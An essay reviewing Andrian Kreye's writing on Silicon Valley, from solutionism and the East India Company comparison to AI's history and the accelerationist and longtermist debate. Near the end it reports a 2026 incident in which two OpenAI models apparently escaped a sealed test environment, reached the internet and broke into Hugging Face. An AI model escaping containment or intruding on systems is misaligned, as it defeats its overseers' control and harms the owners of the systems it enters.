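Kreye is more original on solutionism. Morozov had popularized the word in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013), using it for an ideology that recasts politics, health, education and policing as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Kreye calls it the dogma of finding a pragmatic or technological solution for every imaginable problem, but adds that it is essentially scientific thinking, which has so far mostly advanced humankind.

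In the 2013 interview *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll had raised a similar point with Morozov, asking whether human beings weren't solutionists by nature. Morozov agreed that solutionism is part of normal problem-solving. But with sensors, smartphones and social networks everywhere, he argued, people had begun to treat inefficiency or ambiguity as a problem because they now had the means to remove it. He also complained about using apps to regulate citizens when laws could regulate the industry. A food company can print calories on every packet and feel relieved of the duty to use less sugar.

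So Kreye defends something that Morozov hadn't attacked. Nobody thinks Ebola is a virtue mistaken for a problem, and a doctor who wants a cooler suit is not a solutionist in Morozov's sense. The think tank ITIF misses the same distinction when it objects that Morozov gives no convincing reason why social problems should not be solved. Scientific thinking also includes doubt about whether a solution will work. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *How to Think about Progress* describes a "horizon bias", the belief that whatever we can imagine doing with technology is nearly within reach. The mood Kreye found in Vancouver sounds more like this bias than like science.

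The American technology reporter Farhad Manjoo had a better reply, which the German blogger Weiß (2013) quoted with approval in *Morozov und das schiefe Bild des Silicon Valley*. Manjoo said the real industry was messier and more divided than Morozov described. Apple, its most profitable company, wanted to sell people things and had no interest in improving politics. Weiß thought it was easier to treat the Valley as a sect. The Valley's critics had their own social circles, and Weiß joked that Manjoo's only mistake was that Frank Schirrmacher, then a publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine, would never invite him to dinner.

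Manjoo's objection also applies to Kreye. TED selects for people with big ideas and the confidence to present them on stage, so anyone who goes there to measure the industry's optimism will find a lot of it.

Even so, the interview contains a good argument for going. Schüll had spent time among people who track their own sleep, diet and moods, and found them more playful and self-doubting than Morozov's book suggested. When she asked what he might be missing, Morozov said he couldn't stand them, but admitted that more time with them would have made his account subtler. Kreye was willing to spend the time, but he brought back nothing from his evening comparable to Schüll's descriptions of what the self-trackers did and said at their meetings.

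### Euphoric skepticism

Kreye worries about the combination of this problem-solving with libertarianism and anarcho-capitalism, which he considers untested. He writes that it leaves him with "euphoric skepticism". He ends by asking whether one can build economic monopolies and still make the world better, and calls this dilemma the one factor that nobody can yet calculate or quantify. This puts him closer to Morozov than he seems to notice, because solutionism can't handle a question that nobody can answer by calculation.

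According to Schulz, Thiel had already argued in his advice to founders that a "creative monopoly means new products that benefit everybody", while competition leaves nobody with a profit. That may explain why the first years of a monopoly are good for customers. But Thiel also advises founders to keep the monopoly for as long as possible, and a company without competitors has less reason to keep pleasing customers. Bilton (2019) concluded in *Death to the New Establishment (Long May They Reign!)* that the new masters were even more ruthless than the old guard.

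Bill Gates, who appears in Kreye's first scene, shows that ruthless people can still do good. An American court ruled in 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly. His Microsoft fortune has helped to nearly wipe out the Guinea worm, a parasite that used to afflict millions of Africans. Kreye reports with admiration that the Gates foundation has more money to fight malaria than the World Health Organization, but he doesn't ask who decides how to spend it. Unlike the WHO, whose member states vote on its budget, the foundation sets its budget without any outside vote.

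## The 2024 book: digital pioneers, monopolies and the prophets of AI

Kreye had ended his report from TED by asking whether one can build monopolies and still make the world better. In *Der Geist aus der Maschine* (2024), he tells how the monopolies came about. The title means roughly "the ghost out of the machine", but *Geist* also means mind or spirit. Kreye names his early chapters after periods of human history, from the hunters and gatherers to the robber barons. He writes that he offers a reporter's experience, not a historian's analysis, and he makes much of his argument through portraits of people he met.

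Kreye starts in 1989 because he thinks the end of the Cold War changed who paid for computer science. The American military, which had been the world's largest user of computers, could wait a long time for results, but the corporations and investors who replaced it could not. Kreye's example is Danny Hillis, who had combined 64,000 processors in a machine so fast that no existing software could exploit it. The only people who approached him were from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and they wanted AI that could recognise targets. For many scientists after Hillis, Kreye writes, the goal became an idea to take to the stock market rather than the eureka moment. Hillis is an odd model for them, since his company went bankrupt in 1994. Still, the chapter fills a gap in Kreye's 2014 comment, which traced the computer's development to people's wishes and gave the state no role.

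### Negroponte and Minsky at MIT

Kreye visited the MIT Media Lab in the spring of 1989 without enthusiasm. He was 26, lived in New York and preferred hip-hop pioneers to people who talked about storage capacity. He left the instructions for his modem in a kitchen cupboard.

The lab's founder, Nicholas Negroponte, had a tailored suit, a politician's handshake and a film star's smile. When he heard that his guest came from Munich, he remarked how lovely it was there, so close to the Alps, which Kreye calls a simple politician's trick that works. Negroponte predicted that telephones, books, newspapers, film and television would merge into one medium with the computer at its centre. His slogan for this was "Atoms to bits", and his staff treated another of his sentences as dogma: "Computing is not about computers anymore, it's about living."

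Looking back, Kreye finds that Negroponte often sounded like a megalomaniac and was damn right. The lab was working on touchscreens, personalised newspapers and wearable computers, all of which now exist. But successes are easy to pick out 35 years later, and Kreye overstates one of them. He writes that the Back Seat Driver project was meant to steer cars without human help, but it was a navigation system that spoke directions to a human driver.

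Kreye is better at explaining why the vision sold. Television stations, publishers and electronics makers had billions to spend and no interest in an abstract principle like artificial intelligence, but they understood a man who promised to unite all media. Kreye writes that the industry was soon selling habits instead of objects. "Habits" is a harsher word than the "wishes" of 2014, because a habit can long outlast the wish behind it.

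Kreye remembers Marvin Minsky, one of the two godfathers of AI, as a man with a hawk's face and horn-rimmed glasses who found even the small talk at a dinner exhausting, but who warmed up when someone brought him an interesting question. At the time, AI was in one of its "winters", when money and researchers moved elsewhere because the machines had fallen so far short of expectations. Minsky had recently published *The Society of Mind*, which explains a mind as a great many small processes that he called agents. Each agent can do only one simple thing that takes no thought, and intelligence arises when agents join together in certain ways.

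Kreye was impressed by the speed of Hillis's computer. Minsky told him that in future a computer's power would matter less than how many other computers it was connected to. Kreye realised only later that Minsky had predicted the triumph of the internet. Both portraits are more informative than the one of the Edge dinner, because in them Kreye reports what his hosts said.

### The ravers of 1991

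Two years later Kreye went to California. In Silicon Valley he saw office blocks behind ornamental shrubs, smelled gardenias and met friendly people who revealed little. He found the revolution an hour to the north, at two in the morning, at a rave called Toon Town on the edge of San Francisco's Mission District. Three young men who were more hackers than musicians played from a gallery. In the side rooms people tried virtual-reality helmets, and glasses with pulsing lights that supposedly harmonised their brain waves. Hardly anyone drank alcohol, and the bar sold "smart drinks", food supplements meant to improve thinking. Everyone was welcome, unlike at New York's clubs, which had doormen and codes that were hard to work out.

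The ravers told Kreye about techno-shamans and a world community that would use the internet to create a *Weltgeist*, a world spirit. They saw digital culture as a continuation of the hippie movement and believed computers would finally bring about the Age of Aquarius. One of them lived in Haight-Ashbury, the hippies' old quarter, and showed Kreye the Well, an early online network that Stewart Brand had founded with the doctor Larry Brilliant.

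Brand belonged to both periods. He had toured America with the novelist Ken Kesey's Merry Pranksters in their painted bus. In 1966, while on LSD on his roof, he decided that people would think differently about the Earth if they could see a picture of it alone in space. He later put such a picture on the cover of his *Whole Earth Catalog*, part magazine and part mail-order catalogue, which first appeared in 1968. It recommended tools from hammers to desktop calculators, and books on anything from glass-blowing to cybernetics. Kreye admires the unideological thinking he finds in it, in which socialist justice and libertarian freedom belonged to the same struggle, though Barbrook and Cameron had called a similar mixture an ideology.

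Kreye also wants to correct the most famous slogan of digital culture, "Information wants to be free". At a hackers' conference in 1984, Brand said that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable, and also wants to be free, because distributing it keeps getting cheaper. He was describing a conflict, but others adopted only the second half as a creed. Kreye thinks that this misunderstanding deprived whole industries of their livelihood, culture above all. Falling distribution costs probably did more of the damage, since people would have copied music even without the slogan.

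### Turner's two countercultures

In 2015 Kreye wrote that it was misleading to see Silicon Valley as the true heir of the counterculture. In the book he introduces Brand as a leading thinker of the hippie movement and then of the digital one. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the ravers' conviction was their own, and raves in San Francisco were different from companies in Palo Alto. But Brand both published the hippies' catalogue and co-founded one of the first online communities, which is hard to reconcile with the 2015 essay.

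Turner offers an explanation in *Don't Be Evil*, a 2017 interview with the magazine Logic, where he distinguishes two countercultures. The New Left used politics to change politics, cared about institutions and wasn't afraid of hierarchy. The other group, which he calls the New Communalists, were the commune founders he had described in Die Zeit. When the communes failed, many former members were still in the Bay Area and needed work, and the computer industry was growing around them. Brand and the people around his catalogue began to see the computer as the tool that could achieve what LSD and communes had not.

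Kreye was right that the Valley did not inherit socialism, which was closer to the New Left, but it did inherit something, as the ravers believed. Turner likes this inheritance less than they did. He says charismatic men took charge in the communes once there were no formal rules, and many communes were among the most authoritarian and racially segregated places he has studied. People who abolish politics also lose the means to negotiate openly over who gets what. This is a serious objection to the idea of a cyberspace in which everyone is equal.

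Turner also describes the Valley as a steadily liberal, Democratic region. He attributes its libertarian image partly to real libertarians such as Thiel and partly to East Coast reporters who want heroes and so separate them from the context that produced them. Kreye avoids this mistake when he explains who paid for the Media Lab. He seems more prone to it in later chapters, which, according to his own summaries, describe how a Ku Klux Klan leader in Florida laid the foundations for hatred on the net and how an Australian hacker revolutionised journalism.

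### Silicon Valley as the East India Company

In the book's preface, Kreye writes that Silicon Valley is the East India Company of our time, richer and therefore more powerful than the country it operates from. At its height around 1800, the British trading company had more wealth and more soldiers than the Crown, with an army of 200,000. In 2021 Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together took in $1.4 trillion, nearly twice the following year's American military budget of $766 billion.

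Kreye compares the five companies' total revenue, $1.4 trillion, with only one part of federal spending. These figures show that the companies handle sums on the scale of a large state's spending, but not that they are richer than the United States. Most of the revenue went on wages, suppliers and other costs, leaving a combined profit of a little over $300 billion. The federal government took in about $4 trillion that year.

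The East India Company's soldiers are a bigger problem for the comparison, because the company conquered territory and collected taxes by force, which Apple cannot do. It was also a single company with a royal charter, whereas the five compete with one another in advertising, cloud computing and AI. A later chapter summary suggests a better parallel. It notes that Facebook has three billion subscribers, more people than any nation or religion has. Facebook sets rules for these subscribers, who cannot vote it out.

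Kreye writes that the Crown stepped in at the height of the Company's power, mainly with laws, and that the digital industry has reached a similar point. But Parliament had begun to intervene much earlier, in 1773, when the Company needed a government loan, and in 1784 it put the Company's political affairs under a government board. The conquests continued for decades, and Britain took over the rule of India only in 1858, after a great uprising. If the comparison holds, a first round of laws is likely to achieve little.

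### Facebook's "hell machine"

The chapter summaries are much harsher than the 2014 comment, which said that Silicon Valley's engineers had seldom worked against people. The summaries say that the digital companies have sold people dependence and distraction as the future and as rebellion. In their account, Mark Zuckerberg built a "Höllenmaschine" (hell machine) and lost control of it long ago, and the dynamics of Facebook's algorithms fuelled a genocide in Southeast Asia, evidently that of the Rohingya in Myanmar. They also say that Elon Musk hijacked the central organ of the world's opinion-makers, meaning Twitter, and opened it to extremists.

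One-sentence summaries can only state such charges without supporting them, and at least one goes too far. Kreye writes that a small London firm, clearly Cambridge Analytica, used the surveillance machine on Donald Trump's behalf to hijack the American election. The firm did exploit the data of millions of Facebook users, but nobody has shown that this decided the result. The charge that Zuckerberg has lost control of his machine is more careful than it sounds, since he may be reckless without being malicious. Kreye had never claimed that good intentions make a product safe.

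### Fairy dust

Kreye thinks the trouble with AI begins with its name. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a conference. According to Kreye, its subject was a method of Minsky's with the unintelligible name "stochastic neural analog reinforcement" calculation, so McCarthy called it artificial intelligence, which sounded like science fiction and creation. Kreye calls the term the first cloud of fairy dust and says it began to mystify the technology, distracting people from the fact that they were submitting to rigid procedures of sorting and calculating.

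The anecdote is partly wrong. The unintelligible phrase was the name of SNARC, a machine Minsky built in 1951. It used vacuum tubes to imitate forty nerve cells and learned to find its way through a simulated maze through rewards for correct moves. McCarthy's conference covered much more, including language and abstract concepts, and he later said he had wanted a name that kept his field apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. But Kreye's main point doesn't depend on the anecdote. The name "artificial intelligence" raised high expectations, which made the later disappointments worse.

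One of the book's epigraphs is the linguist Emily Bender's suggestion that the discussion would be much clearer if people said "automation" instead of "AI". Kreye doesn't take this advice. He writes of a new form of life in the machines' hearts of glass and silicon, and ranks the digital world with fire, printing and electricity as the fourth big bang of the human mind. He also claims that AI systems are the first machines to follow the rules of computer science instead of the laws of physics. But computers do obey the laws of physics, and they need electricity to run, for which Kreye himself had worked out the bill in 2018.

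### Accelerationists and longtermists

According to the summary of his chapter on automation, Kreye argues that the AI debate split into euphoric and apocalyptic camps twenty years before the boom and took on religious traits that it never lost. In the preface he complains that some AI pioneers describe the end of humanity as if the technology were a monster, a meteorite or a weapon of mass destruction. The last example weakens his contrast between technology and these threats, because a nuclear bomb is also a technology.

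He names no movements there. Two that have shaped the debate are accelerationism, whose supporters want to speed up technical progress and AI above all, and longtermism, the view that our actions' effect on the far future is a key moral priority.

The investor Andreessen (2023) makes the accelerationist case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he calls such preventable deaths a form of murder. This is a strong argument against delay for its own sake. But Andreessen counts only the lives that AI might save. If AI could also kill on a large scale, the same concern for lives would be a reason to slow down.

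Andreessen's manifesto is good evidence for the religious traits Kreye describes. He brings "the good news", compares AI to the philosopher's stone and closes with a list of patron saints. The list also bears on the ancestry Kreye proposed in 2015, since it includes David Friedman, whom Kreye had named without giving evidence, and Stewart Brand, whom he had left out.

Longtermists argue that if humanity survives for millions of years, trillions of people could live, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction might do more good than almost anything else. They rank AI that doesn't share human values among the most likely causes of extinction, along with engineered pathogens. Even people who reject the arithmetic about trillions of people already count future lives if they want to limit climate change for the sake of those not yet born.

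The philosopher Alice Crary objects in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that such numbers make the suffering of living people look small. She accuses the movement's leading authors, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, of treating climate change as less urgent than AI because it is less likely to kill everyone. This is a good argument against a priority that rests on trillions of imagined people, but it doesn't answer the worry that AI could kill the people alive today. Crary (2026) describes longtermism as an ideological tool for presenting the building of AI with general, human-like abilities as philanthropy. That fits Musk, whom she quotes as saying that his businesses "are philanthropy", better than it fits longtermists who think such a system might exterminate us.

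The writer Molly White argues in *Effective obfuscation* (Citation Needed, 2023) that effective accelerationism and effective altruism, the charity movement from which longtermism grew, both put "a thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. She may be right about many of the people involved, but their motives don't settle whether AI is dangerous.

Kreye's two camps also overlap more than he suggests in his summary. Longtermists fear extinction because they expect a glorious future if humanity avoids it, so the same person can be both euphoric and apocalyptic.

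### "No need to be afraid"

Kreye draws one lesson from his history and leaves the rest to his readers. He writes that nobody need be afraid of digitalisation or artificial intelligence. He acknowledges that almost half of all Germans and more than half of Americans are afraid, and he calls their concrete fears justified, including those of job losses, false news, autonomous weapons and the loss of control. He reassures readers that AI dates from the 1950s and that people have had more than thirty years to gain experience with digital technology.

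He then quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said in 2017 that AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation and that "we just don't know". Kreye thinks this is still right, but it means he can't know that fear is unnecessary. That verdict makes more sense as advice about attitude, and Kreye does say that the past can take away people's fear and sharpen their caution. He is evidently still interested in people who approach AI with curiosity. After the filmmaker Alexander Kluge died in March 2026, aged 94, Kreye wrote in the Süddeutsche that AI had become Kluge's "last adventure", according to DLD.

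A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, as Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) mentioned a researcher who found this worrying. Days after the disclosure, Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived and would be "awesome for the world".

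The break-in supports Kreye in part. It hardly resembles the work of a monster, since it happened during a test that OpenAI itself had set up, and people have dealt with attacks on companies' computers for decades. But his thirty years of experience are mostly with software that did damage while doing what its owners wanted, such as keeping people on Facebook. Here, the models got out of a test that OpenAI had sealed off. Kreye writes in the same preface that AI can now act independently, and past experience is less useful for judging that ability than any other. The break-in is a documented case that supports the fear of losing control, which he had called justified.

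Some of the alarm comes from the industry itself. In September, *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* (Lagozinski, 2026) reported that AI companies were calling for a slower pace and that experts doubted the companies' motives were altruistic. The experts may well be right, but a danger can be real even if a company has selfish reasons to warn of it.
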